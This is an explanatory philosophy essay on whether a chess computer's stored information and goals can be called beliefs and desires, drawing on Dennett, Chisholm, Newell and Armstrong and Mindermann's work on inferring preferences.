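# Ascribing beliefs and desires to computational systems: is possessing information the same as believing?

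## What does it mean to predict a computer by its information and goals?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by ascribing information and goals to it and working out what it would be rational for it to do. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose leading example was a chess-playing computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett argued that anyone who plays against such a machine already ascribes information and goals to it, and that calling these its beliefs and desires is only "a small step" further. How small the step is depends on what it takes to possess information.

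In philosophy, a state is "intentional" when it has content, meaning that it is about something or represents things as being a certain way. The word does not mean "done on purpose" here. Intending to do something is just one intentional state among many, including beliefs, hopes, fears and memories. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term goes back to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the philosopher Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century to distinguish the mental from the physical.

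Content is what a state or signal represents, and English usually expresses it in a that-clause. Suppose Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, the French politician, is a Socialist (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry). The words after "that" give the content, and the verb gives Ava's attitude to it. If she feared or wished it instead, the content would be the same. Philosophers call an attitude towards a content a propositional attitude. Belief and desire are the standard examples.

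### Three stances

Someone playing a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physical stance. They would start from the machine's actual physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until a move comes out. This method assumes nothing about what the machine is for, so it still works when the machine breaks down. Dennett holds that only the physical stance lets us predict malfunctions, and we use it mostly for simple ones, as when we predict that a computer will not respond because it is unplugged. But a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to track, so nobody can predict a chess move this way in practice, though it is possible in principle.

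From the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and relies on what the parts or the program are supposed to do. In *True Believers*, a later restatement of his view, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. A programmer can likewise predict what a chess computer will do by following the program's instructions for a given input. The predictor can choose how finely to describe the system, so its smallest parts might be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. At every level the predictor assumes that each part does its job, so a malfunction can make the prediction wrong. If someone pumps the alarm clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer tell from its setting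 when it will ring and have to use physics instead. Dennett also thought that the best chess programs of 1971 had already grown too complex for their own designers to predict from the design.

The opponent at the board instead asks what the best move would be and expects the computer to play it. In taking this intentional stance, he assumes that the machine will work as designed and that the design is good, so the machine will pick the most rational move. "Rational" here refers only to optimal design relative to a goal, or to several goals of different weight, within a set of constraints.

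The intentional stance assumes more, so it can fail in more ways. Its predictions can fail because of a burnt-out component or a weakness in the program, since reasoning about good chess won't lead anyone to expect a move caused by a bug. The predictor may also be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or may be too weak a player to find the best move. Some positions have no single best move. Dennett admits that these predictions are precarious, and credits the programmers' skill for making them come true often enough to be useful. Predictions can also be useful without being exact. In *True Believers* he points out that a typical position offers a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, so a predictor who can rule out the rest has already achieved a good deal.

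A person can move between the stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. If a system turns out to be irrational in more and more ways, the predictor has to keep adding exceptions, until it becomes easier to drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the system's design instead.

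### When the computer's record is wrong

According to Dennett, someone making an intentional prediction about a computer asks what it would be most rational for the computer to do, given goals *x*, *y*, *z*, constraints *a*, *b*, *c*, and information *p*, *q*, *r* about the present state of affairs. In chess, the goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information covers at least where the pieces stand and may also cover the opponent, for instance that he cannot see four moves ahead or is too fond of exchanging knights for bishops.

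Dennett adds that the information includes any misinformation. He gives no example of a misinformed chess computer, but one is easy to construct. The machines of his time could not see the board. ChessBase, a publisher of chess software, describes a program at a 1970 computer championship in New York whose operator entered the opponent's moves with a light pen, touching first the piece and then its destination square. The program then chose its reply from its own record of the position, which would be wrong if the operator touched the wrong square.

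Suppose the computer is playing White in a chess endgame. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is threatening to move its rook to e8, which would be checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Black sees the threat and moves the rook from b2 to b8, where it guards the back row. The operator, entering Black's move in a hurry, touches b7 instead of b8.

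On the real board, moving White's rook to e8 is now a blunder. Black takes the rook and should win, whereas a quiet pawn move by White would keep the game level. In the computer's record, Black's rook is on b7, where it can neither capture a piece on e8 nor block the check, so the same rook move is checkmate.

A spectator who looks at the board and asks what White ought to play will predict a quiet move. A spectator who saw the operator's slip will ask what White ought to play given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess, and the computer's record, which has a black rook on b7. This second spectator will correctly predict rook to e8, because the computer will play that move if it works as designed, and it will lose the rook.

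The second spectator ascribes to the computer the false content *that the black rook is on b7*. Listing the actual positions of the pieces would not have produced the correct prediction, and neither would leaving b7 out. The prediction depends just as much on the computer's goal. If someone had set the program to lose as fast as possible, the same record would lead us to predict almost any move except rook to e8.

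The mistake also concerns only one of the ten pieces. The second spectator assumes that the computer has the other nine right and reads their positions from the board. This fits the rule for ascribing beliefs in *True Believers*, which is to start with the relevant truths that the system has been in a position to learn, and to ascribe a falsehood only when something specific explains it, as the slip of the pen does here.

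A programmer with access to the machine's memory could have predicted the same blunder from the design stance, by running through the instructions on the stored values. So the example does not prove that such predictions require talk of information. But the spectator can make the prediction much faster, without the whole program, from one sentence about a rook. That sentence works only if it gives the position as the computer has stored it.

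Something close to this happened in London in December 1995, when Garry Kasparov, then a world champion, played the program Fritz. On his seventh move Kasparov put a bishop on a6. According to Keene (1996), in *Optical Ilyushin*, a chess column in *The Spectator*, the operator did not notice and keyed in the more usual square, b7. Two moves later Fritz advanced a pawn to f3. Against a bishop on b7 this is a standard idea, since it helps to block the bishop's diagonal. Against a bishop on a6 it was a waste of time, and Keene puts it down to a "misapprehension" about where the bishop was. The Independent's *Chess* column gives the same diagnosis. The operator corrected the position, the moves already played had to stand, and Fritz lost. (The accounts disagree on details. Keene has the error coming to light around move twelve and calls the program Fritz 3.1, while the Independent's columnist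 puts the discovery at move nine and, like Fritz's publisher ChessBase, calls it Fritz 4.)

Neither columnist mentions anyone who predicted the pawn move, so this is an explanation after the event, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Fritz also played the move instantly, so it may have come from a stored list of opening moves and involved little calculation. Still, the columnists explained the pointless move by what the operator had typed and did not question the program's competence. This matches Dennett's remark that when a person does something unexpected, we first suppose that he did not hear or did not see, and only later doubt that he is rational.

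### The small step

In about a paragraph, Dennett argues for calling the computer's information and goals "beliefs" and "desires." His argument has the following steps.

1. An opponent predicts the chess computer by ascribing information (including misinformation) and goals to it, and working out the most reasonable move.
2. Possessing information or misinformation is just as intentional a notion as believing.
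3. The goals of the computer need an intentional specification too, just as desires do.
4. So it is a small step to call the information the computer's beliefs, and its goals and subgoals its desires.

The first step describes what players do, and the example of the misplaced rook shows what it involves. A sceptic is most likely to question the second step. Many people accept that a computer has information but object to the word "belief", because "information" sounds like a neutral engineering term. Dennett replies that the term isn't neutral, at least in this use. He means that the computer possesses information in a sense that goes beyond storing it, as understanding an encyclopaedia goes beyond owning one. He calls this "epistemic possession" and describes it as an analogue of belief. His test of what counts as intentional relies, without much argument, on how words such as "believes"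 behave in sentences.

Later in the same paper, Dennett extends the point to science. A theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a message assumes that something can read it, since a message is no use otherwise. Dennett calls this assumption a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by explaining the reader in terms of mechanisms that do not themselves understand anything. He thinks neurophysiologists make the same assumption when they speak of nerves transmitting information, often without admitting it. If he is right, people who accept "information" but reject "belief" have already accepted the feature of belief that worried them.

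Dennett states the third step in a single sentence, but the chess case makes it plausible. The computer's goal is for Black's king to be in checkmate. When the opponent ascribes this goal, there is no checkmate on the board, and there may never be one, so he cannot identify the goal by pointing to something that exists. He has to specify its content by saying what would count as reaching it.

There is a gap between these steps and the conclusion, however. Hoping is as intentional as believing, but nobody would think it a small step to rename a person's hopes her beliefs. Two equally intentional notions both involve content, but they may involve different attitudes. Dennett therefore also needs the first step, which shows how the information is used. The opponent treats it as the computer's version of how things stand, and combines it with a goal to predict a move. Belief has this role when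 we predict animals and people. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat to its left and cheese to its right. We suppose that it believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, so we predict that it will go right. The position of the rook has the same role in the prediction about the computer as the position of the cat has in the prediction about the mouse.

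On this reading, the argument depends on both content and role, and critics can dispute either. They can deny that a computer's information has content in the sense that a belief does, or they can accept that it does but argue that believing something takes more than letting it guide one's choices.

### Does the choice of words matter?

Dennett anticipates the objection that a chess computer does not really have beliefs, and he first responds that the word makes no difference to the prediction. In the endgame above, we can say that the computer wants to give checkmate and believes that the black rook is on b7, so it will play rook to e8. We can also say that its goal-specification is checkmate and its information-store has the black rook on b7, and the same calculation predicts rook to e8. One could equally speak of "belief-analogues" or, in Dennett's joking phrase, "Intentional whatnots".

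Dennett's claim holds only if the new vocabulary keeps the contents of the computer's states and the roles those contents play. If the opponent knew only that a certain memory cell held the number 5, he could not work out what it would be sensible for the computer to do. He would have to consult the program to find out what happens next, and so would be back at the design stance.

His other response is to disclaim the stronger thesis altogether. His definition of an intentional system requires only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. It does not require that the system "really" have them. Whether to take the stance is a practical decision, and a player who refuses to take it towards a chess computer makes no error of fact, though he will probably lose. The stance works whatever the machine consists of, wherever it came from, and whether or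 not it is conscious. Nor does Dennett claim that the computer is much like a person. It does nothing except play chess, and he calls its rationality "pinched and artificial". (By 1981 he was prepared to say that any system this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense, which is a good deal bolder.)

If the prediction is the same whether we say the computer has beliefs or information, Dennett's opponent loses nothing by speaking of its beliefs. But the prediction's success also gives no reason to prefer that word. Someone who thinks the computer believes the rook is on b7 and someone who thinks it merely has that information will both correctly expect the rook to go to e8. To settle their disagreement, they would have to examine what possessing information and believing each require.

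## What makes a notion intentional, and does information pass the test?

To show that possessing information is as intentional as believing, Dennett needs a test for whether a notion is intentional. He looks at what we can and cannot infer from sentences containing idioms such as "believes that". Other philosophers had already developed this method to make an older claim about minds precise.

### From minds to sentences

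In 1874 Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself and that no physical phenomenon does, a feature he called "intentional inexistence". In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm identified a clear idea behind this obscure phrase, that a mental attitude can have an object that does not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if none existed, but he could sit in his tub only if the tub existed.

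Chisholm turned this idea into a test of existence. A sentence containing a name or description is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing named or described exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes. He added a similar test of truth for sentences that contain a clause. "James believes there are tigers in India" is intentional because neither it nor its denial implies that there are tigers in India, or that there aren't. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails because it implies that he went, and "He is able to visit India" fails because its denial implies that he does not go.

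These tests miss verbs such as "know" and "see", because people can know only what is true and see only what is there. Chisholm covered these verbs with a substitution test. If swapping two descriptions of the same thing turns a true sentence into a false one, the sentence is intentional. In 1944, for example, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president, but nobody knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

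The idea behind the substitution test goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who used it in 1892 to analyse reported speech. W. V. Quine later called sentence positions that resist substitution "referentially opaque". Philosophers also call them intensional, with an s, which is easily confused with intentional, with a t. According to Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, William Kneale separated the two words in 1968. An intensional context is a position in a sentence where replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Intentionality belongs to states of mind themselves, whether or not anyone reports them. Reports of beliefs are usually intensional, but a belief itself cannot be, because it is not a sentence.

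Chisholm restated Brentano's claim as one about language. He proposed that we can describe everything that is not psychological without intentional sentences, but that to describe believing or perceiving we must either use such sentences or invent special terms that we need nowhere else. His example is saying that a man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive" instead of saying that he takes something to be a deer. Quine agreed that nobody could explain intentional words in other terms, but he took this as a reason to keep them out of science. Dennett attributes Quine's view to a fear that theorists would never explain the intelligence they had assumed in their explanations.

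### Dennett's two marks

In the first footnote of *Intentional Systems*, Dennett defines an idiom as intentional if it meets at least one of two conditions: swapping names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true, or ordinary quantifiers cannot capture the idiom's "objects" in the usual way.

Quantifiers are expressions such as "there is" and "every". If White moved a pawn, then there is a pawn that White moved. But if White is hoping for a second queen, it does not follow that there is a second queen that White is hoping for, since White may never get a pawn to the far side of the board. The inference can also fail when the things exist. Suppose an operator tells a computer only that Black has captured a pawn. The computer has the information that Black captured a pawn, but there is no particular pawn about which it has the information that Black captured it.

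Dennett calls this definition "apparently slapdash", but defends it because philosophers tend to agree about which idioms are intentional even when they agree on no formal criterion. He leaves out Chisholm's test of truth, which is worth restoring here because it is the test on which information and belief are most likely to differ.

### The misplaced rook again

In the endgame described earlier, the operator's slip left the black rook on b7 in the computer's record. On the real board, that rook is on b8 and is the piece guarding Black's back row. If the computer believes that the black rook is on b7, it does not follow that it believes that the piece guarding the back row is on b7. In its record nothing guards the back row, which is why it plays rook to e8.

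If we replace "believes" with "has the information", the reasoning stays the same. Nor do we first have to decide whether a computer can believe anything, since the tests concern only what would follow if the report were true. They give these results for five sentences about the endgame:

| Sentence | Does it resist substitution? | Does it resist ordinary quantifiers? | Does it leave the truth of its content open? |
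|---|---|---|---|
| The computer **believes that** the black rook is on b7. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The computer **has the information that** the black rook is on b7. | Yes | Yes | Only if information can be false |
| The computer **is misinformed that** the black rook is on b7. | Yes | Yes | No, it implies that the rook is not on b7 |
| The computer **stores the string** "black rook b7". | No, except inside the quotation marks | No | It has no that-clause to test |
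| The pen's signal **indicates that** the operator touched b7. | Yes | Yes, if the signal is vague enough | No, in the strict sense it implies that he did |

Everyday speech is looser than the first column suggests. A spectator might say that the computer thinks the piece guarding the back row is on b7. He would be right if he were using his own description to pick out the rook, without suggesting that the computer would describe it that way. Read this way, the sentence stays true if we substitute another description of the same rook. But "has the information that" can be read this way too, so this reading does not distinguish it from "believes that".

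Information and belief both have Dennett's two marks, so only the test of truth can distinguish them. Some philosophers hold that nothing false counts as information. If so, "has the information that" implies the truth of what follows it, as "knows that" does, and the second sentence in the table would be false because the computer has only misinformation. This would not damage Dennett's argument. "Knows that" still resists substitution, which is why Chisholm needed the substitution test. Dennett also compares belief with possessing "information or misinformation", and saying that the computer has one or the other that the rook is on b7 leaves open where the rook is, just as a report of belief does.

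The sentence about the string seems to report an ordinary relation between a machine and some characters, even though quotation also blocks substitution. As Place points out, if Philip uttered the words "Tully denounced Catiline", we cannot conclude that he uttered the words "Cicero denounced Catiline", even though Tully was Cicero. Swapping words inside the quotation marks of "black rook b7" likewise produces a different string. But the quoted words stand for a string here, not a rook, and the sentence remains true if we replace them with another name for the same string, such as "the last string the operator entered". And if the computer stores a string, there is a string that it stores. This supports Dennett's insistence that the possession he has in mind is more than storage.

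The last sentence in the table is more awkward for him. The pen's signal indicates that the operator touched b7, and b7 was the wrong square. But the signal does not indicate that the operator touched the wrong square, because exactly the same signal would have arrived if b7 had been right. So substitution fails, although the sentence describes only a pen and a wire. The quantifier test can give the same result. If the pen were less precise, its signal might indicate that the operator had touched one of two neighbouring squares, without there being either square of which it indicated that he had touched that one. (The philosopher Fred Dretske accepted that such signals have a low degree of intentionality.)

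### The line that looks longer

The logic of these sentences would matter little to psychology if psychologists could predict behaviour without them. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner hoped to do so by finding laws that connect physical stimuli with bodily movements. In Dennett's view, Skinner's experiments succeed only because the apparatus hides the intentional prediction they depend on.

Dennett imagines strapping a mathematician into a box like those in which Skinner trained rats, so that he can move only his head. The man faces a card asking how much seven times five is and two buttons, marked 35 and 34. The experimenter shocks his feet a few times and then plays the words "Answer now!" Dennett predicts that the man, with no training, will press 35 with his forehead. We could state this prediction purely in terms of sounds and head movements, but we arrive at it by assuming that the man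 understands the question, knows the answer and wants to give it.

Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. A law about movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into empty air, but Dennett expects it to take a fifth step.

A behaviourist can answer that the mouse learned to achieve an effect in its environment, the bar going down, by whatever movements were necessary. Dennett objects to this answer using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Suppose we reward a man for pushing the button under the longer of two pictures, of pencils or cigars for instance, until he does it reliably. If he has learned to bring about an actual effect, choosing the picture that is longer, the illusion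 should not fool him. But anyone would predict that he will choose the line that looks longer.

This is a thought experiment, and Dennett reports no trial. It would work better if the lines were unequal, because when they are equal the behaviourist's theory makes no definite prediction about which one the man will choose. Suppose we lengthen the line that looks shorter, but not enough to cancel the illusion. The behaviourist's theory then implies that he will push the button under the lengthened line, while the intentional prediction is that he will push the button under the other. To get the right answer, we have to say that he takes the shorter line to be the longer one. That is a report of a false content, like the report that the computer has the rook on b7. Dennett argues that Skinner's boxes conceal the need for such reports by leaving almost no room for the subject's beliefs to differ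 from the facts.

The behaviourist has another reply, which Dennett does not discuss: the man may have learned to respond to a pattern of stimulation in the eye that longer lines normally produce and the arrowheads also produce. That could well be true, but the behaviourist would have to specify the pattern without describing it as whatever makes a line look longer. Chisholm shows how such specifications can go wrong. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed, in effect, that a man takes something to be a dog when his body is in the state that it must be in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. This definition allows the man to mistake a fox for a dog, but it also implies that he takes any dog that stimulates his senses to be a dog, so he could never mistake a dog for a fox. Chisholm doesn't claim to have proved that every such definition must fail, and he grants that some simple expectations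 of animals and infants may be definable.

### Acids, glass and the rules of chess

The Müller-Lyer case suggests that intentional reports are useful. It is less certain that the formal marks pick out those reports and nothing else, as the pen's signal has already shown. The rules of chess raise the same difficulty. They guarantee that the bishop White starts with on c1 never stands on a light square. Suppose that in some game this bishop is also the last piece Black captured. The rules do not guarantee that the last piece Black captured never stands on a light square, because they would have allowed Black to capture a knight instead. Substitution fails here in a statement about what must be the case, even though the statement does not concern anyone's beliefs.

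Some statements about what is possible or probable come even closer to reports of belief. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, an earlier version of his account, Chisholm (1952) conceded that "It is possible that it will rain" and "It is probable that it will rain" both passed the criterion he was then using. His 1957 test of truth excludes the first, since "It is not possible that it will rain" implies that it won't, but it does not exclude the second. Replacing a term with another for the same thing can also make a statement of probability false. It may be probable that Black will lose even if Black is the player who will win, but it is not probable that the player who will win will lose. And it may be probable that a pawn will be promoted even if no particular pawn will probably be promoted. So "It is probable that" has all three features of "believes that". One could reply that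 probability is a measure of someone's belief or evidence, but that is less plausible for the chance that a radioactive atom will decay.

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argued that the usual accounts of intentionality also fit the causal dispositions of inorganic objects. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as glass tends to break and salt to dissolve. Place sets out their examples. Saying that an object could be affected in a certain way by a falling body does not imply that there is a falling body. Another example concerns substituting one description of an object for another. An acid can turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at some location. The only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass, but it does not follow that the acid can turn the paper into the only object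 with that mass. Martin and Pfeifer describe this as a quick road to panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, and conclude that intentionality needs a better account.

Place rejects the example. It describes a very odd disposition, tied to one piece of paper at one place and time, whereas real dispositions can show themselves in indefinitely many ways. When he tried to build an example from an ordinary one, "The pane of glass is liable to break", every attempt failed. He does accept that the glass passes other traditional tests. Its brittleness points towards an event that has not happened and may never happen, and nothing fixes when it would break or into how many pieces. So Place thinks that being directed at something that need not exist is the mark of dispositions in general, physical ones included. (Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that this way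 of talking again suggests panpsychism, and that an account of dispositions by their functions can do without it.)

Place instead takes failure of substitution as a sign that we are quoting what someone said or would say. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In it, Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a person, he may not know that Victor is a bishop, so we cannot conclude that Joe is pleased that the Bishop has returned. If Joe is a dog, we can draw that conclusion, because the name serves only to identify the man whose return pleased him.

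If this is right, reports of a chess computer's information should behave like reports about the dog, since the computer has no opinions to express in words. The example of the misplaced rook suggests otherwise. A spectator who hears that the computer has the information that the piece guarding the back row is on b7 may well expect the computer to avoid e8, and he'll be wrong. The choice of description matters even though the computer doesn't speak, because its record represents the piece in one way and leaves out another. Place could insist that "the piece guarding the back row" merely identifies the rook, so the report is true but a poor guide to the next move. He would still have to explain the example of the bishop, where there is no speaker to quote.

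### Can the tests be repaired?

Chisholm saw the problem with dispositions and argued that psychological statements are distinctive because we cannot make them without using intentional sentences. We may say that a roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes, but we could say instead that it would suffer damage if there were hurricanes. He similarly rephrased "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" as a statement about which keys one presses and what is on the slip that comes out.

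Statements about a chess computer are harder to paraphrase. We might try to replace "The computer has the information that the black rook is on b7" with "If it is White's turn, the computer will play rook to e8." But this is true only if the computer is trying to win and has the information that the black king is on g8, and those conditions again describe its goals and information. Chisholm found the same problem with statements about people. Suppose we paraphrase "Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station" as "Jones is in a bodily state that meeting his aunt at the railway station would satisfy." Meeting her there might not satisfy that state if he took her for someone else or believed that he was at the bus terminal. To exclude such cases, we have to mention what he perceives and believes.

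The computer differs from a person in one important way, which is that a programmer can derive its move from the instructions and stored values alone. Chisholm could therefore class it with the cash register and say that we use intentional language about it for convenience. Dennett could reply that such a derivation explains the move but leaves out what the computer took the position to be. If the test is whether we could in principle do without intentional language, the computer's information looks less like a human belief than the table suggests, unless a complete description of the brain would also let us do without talk of belief.

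Others have tried to repair the criterion by considering the states themselves rather than the language used to report them. Voltolini (2020), in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional*, discusses an exchange between the philosophers Anders Nes and Tim Crane. Nes's example is a ball disposed to attract a metal pretzel, which it can be even if there are no metal pretzels. If there are also no passions for shrimp-flavoured ice cream, then "metal pretzel" and "passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream" both apply to nothing, but we cannot swap one for the other when describing the ball's disposition. Crane replies that the example shows only that reports of dispositions are intensional, as are statements about what is possible or what the laws of nature require. He adds that a thought represents its object, whereas a disposition does not represent the event in which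 it shows itself.

Voltolini objects that "representing" is just another word for having intentionality, so Crane's addition does not help to define it. He distinguishes the cases by their objects instead. Someone who thinks about the Loch Ness monster is thinking about a particular thing, though it does not exist, whereas there is no particular metal pretzel, real or unreal, that the ball is disposed to attract. Many philosophers would not accept nonexistent things as objects. Even if we accept them, Diogenes was not looking for any particular honest man, so this distinction groups Chisholm's leading example of intentionality with the ball's disposition. Voltolini limits his account to thoughts about particular objects, so it cannot settle what distinguishes information with a general content, such as that Black has captured a pawn.

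These difficulties matter to Dennett because he hoped to use the logical marks of intentionality as a purely formal criterion for detecting every place where a theory takes intelligence for granted. Wherever a theory's wording had these marks, he wrote, "there a little man is concealed". But descriptions of a decaying atom or of the rules that govern a bishop can have the marks when nobody is concealed there. If a notion passes the tests, we have at most a reason to look for a hidden reader. Failing them tells us more, because it shows that a notion such as storing a string does not specify how things are represented as being.

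Dennett is therefore right, by his own marks, that information is as intentional as belief, but the same marks would make "It is probable that" equally intentional. For the small step, he needs content that can be false, as the content of a belief can. The pen's signal indicated that the operator had touched b7, and he had. The computer's record then placed the rook on b7, where it was not. Dennett's two marks apply to reports of both the signal and the record, but Chisholm's test of truth, which Dennett left out, distinguishes them.

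## When is a system's goal a desire?

Dennett calls the chess computer's information its beliefs, and then calls its goals and subgoals its desires. Programmers had already been talking about goals and subgoals for more than ten years.

### Goals and subgoals in a program

The best-known example was the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s to solve logic problems and puzzles with methods like the ones people use. Its main method, means-ends analysis, has four steps.

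1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference between them.
2. Find an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the conditions for the operation hold, carry it out and go back to the first step.
4. If they do not hold, make it a subgoal to bring them about, and apply the same method to the subgoal.

Suppose such a program controls a figure on a grid that has to reach a marked square behind a locked door. The figure is in the wrong place. Walking would change that, but the door is in the way, so opening the door becomes a subgoal. Opening it takes a key, so getting the key becomes a further subgoal. Nothing stands between the figure and the key, so the program sends the figure to the key first.

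Newell and Simon described human thinking in the same way, using the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. He needs his car to cover the distance, but the car needs a new battery, so he looks for a repair shop. Philosophers call a desire instrumental if someone wants a thing only because it leads to something else she wants, and final if she wants it for its own sake. The parent's desire for a battery is instrumental, so if a neighbour offers him a lift, he no longer has a reason to want one that morning. A subgoal should lapse in the same way, so the program should drop the subgoal of fetching the key once it has the information that the door is already open.

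In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Newell proposed a way of describing a system without the steps of its program. At this level a system has only goals, knowledge and possible actions, connected by a principle of rationality. The principle is that if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell also used this principle to define knowledge, as whatever we must ascribe to a system to work out its behaviour from its goals. This is very close to the intentional stance and has the same weakness, because a program that knew the rules of chess would in a sense already know the best move in every position, and no real program can work that out. Newell accepted that descriptions at this level are approximate and often incomplete.

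### Wanting something under a description

Dennett says that we must specify a computer's goals intentionally, as we do desires, but he doesn't explain why. One reason is that a goal, such as checkmate, may never come about.

The other reason is that a system pursues its goal under one description and not another. In the endgame with the misplaced rook, the computer is trying to play rook to e8, but not to play the move that loses a rook, even though these are the same move on the real board. Someone who described its goal the second way would wrongly expect the computer to give its rooks away in other games too.

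It can be difficult to choose the right description of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards a piece of cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or only stop being hungry. A single run towards the cheese fits all of these goals. An experimenter could distinguish some of them, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another condition to a goal and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

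### Fixing beliefs and desires together

We cannot tell from behaviour alone which goals a system has, even with a short list of candidates. In Dennett's example, a man is standing under a tree. This suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him whether he believes that, but his answer helps only if he wants to tell us the truth.

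Some philosophers define belief and desire in terms of each other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, for whom to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For him, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. On such definitions, we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

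The chess computer's move fits opposite goals, depending on where its record places the black rook. Rook to e8 is the right move for a computer that wants to win and wrongly records the black rook on b7. It is also a good move for a computer that wants to lose and correctly records the rook on b8, since Black will take the white rook. A spectator who sees only this move cannot tell which computer he is watching. Later moves will help only if he assumes something about how often the record is wrong.

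Dennett accepts that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, but he says three things anchor them: what a creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. He imagines arriving on a planet where unfamiliar things move about and multiply. If they evolved, we can work out what threatens and sustains them, and so which goals and information would be useful to them. We then ascribe those goals and that information and check our predictions against what they do. In general, Dennett says, a creature's beliefs and desires must be the ones it "ought to have" in its circumstances. For a chess computer, the programmers' intentions take the place of natural selection. Because they meant it to win, we look for a mistake in its record before we conclude that it is trying to lose.

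### Three agents that behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation cannot replace such assumptions. They considered a machine that watches people to learn what they want. To make its task as easy as possible, they supposed the machine already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

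The model of the person has two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner *p* turns those numbers into behaviour, and includes whatever is irrational about the person. The complete pattern of behaviour is the policy *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The machine is given *π* and has to work out *R*.

Consider a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, whether the cheese is on its left or its right. At least three agents would behave like this:

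| Agent | Reward for going towards the cheese | Reward for going away | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes towards the cheese whatever the rewards are |

The first agent wants to approach the cheese, the second wants not to, and the third has no preference. All three do the same thing in every situation, so more observation won't tell them apart. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so we can say that the mouse wants to be eaten by a cat if we assume a strange enough planner.

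Preferring the simplest explanation does little to settle what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. A program can run any planner on its reward function to obtain the policy and then, with a few more lines, turn that policy into any of the three agents in the table. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest explanation. We can also take any plausible account of what someone wants, reverse both the rewards and the planner, and get an account of about the same length on which she wants the opposite.

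All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation we would accept for a human is considerably more complex than the three simple ones, because it has to specify all our biases and how strong they are. They argue for this at length but present it as a conjecture.

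Whether a machine interpreted an agent as rational or anti-rational would greatly affect what it did if it acted on its conclusion. If it decided that the mouse was an anti-rational creature that hated cheese, it would try to help by taking the cheese away. The two interpretations therefore differ in more than notation, unlike instructions to minimise costs and to maximise rewards, which do not give programs opposite desires.

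People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Dennett's assumption of rationality is one of these, and it rules out the anti-rational and indifferent agents but not the first agent. This is a problem when behaviour is less sensible than the mouse's, because we could always say that a system wants, for its own sake, to do exactly what it does. On that account, the computer that blundered with rook to e8 was perfectly rational, because playing rook to e8 in that position was all it wanted. To exclude this, Dennett also needs his assumption about which goals a system is likely to have. For living things, that assumption comes from their need to survive.

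That assumption can also be wrong. Some theories explain human biases as good design for an ancestral environment. Armstrong and Mindermann object that these theories treat our goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they "certainly" are not. People who use contraception are a familiar example.

### Measuring goals by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. On their measure, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that supposing it has the goal helps us predict what it does.

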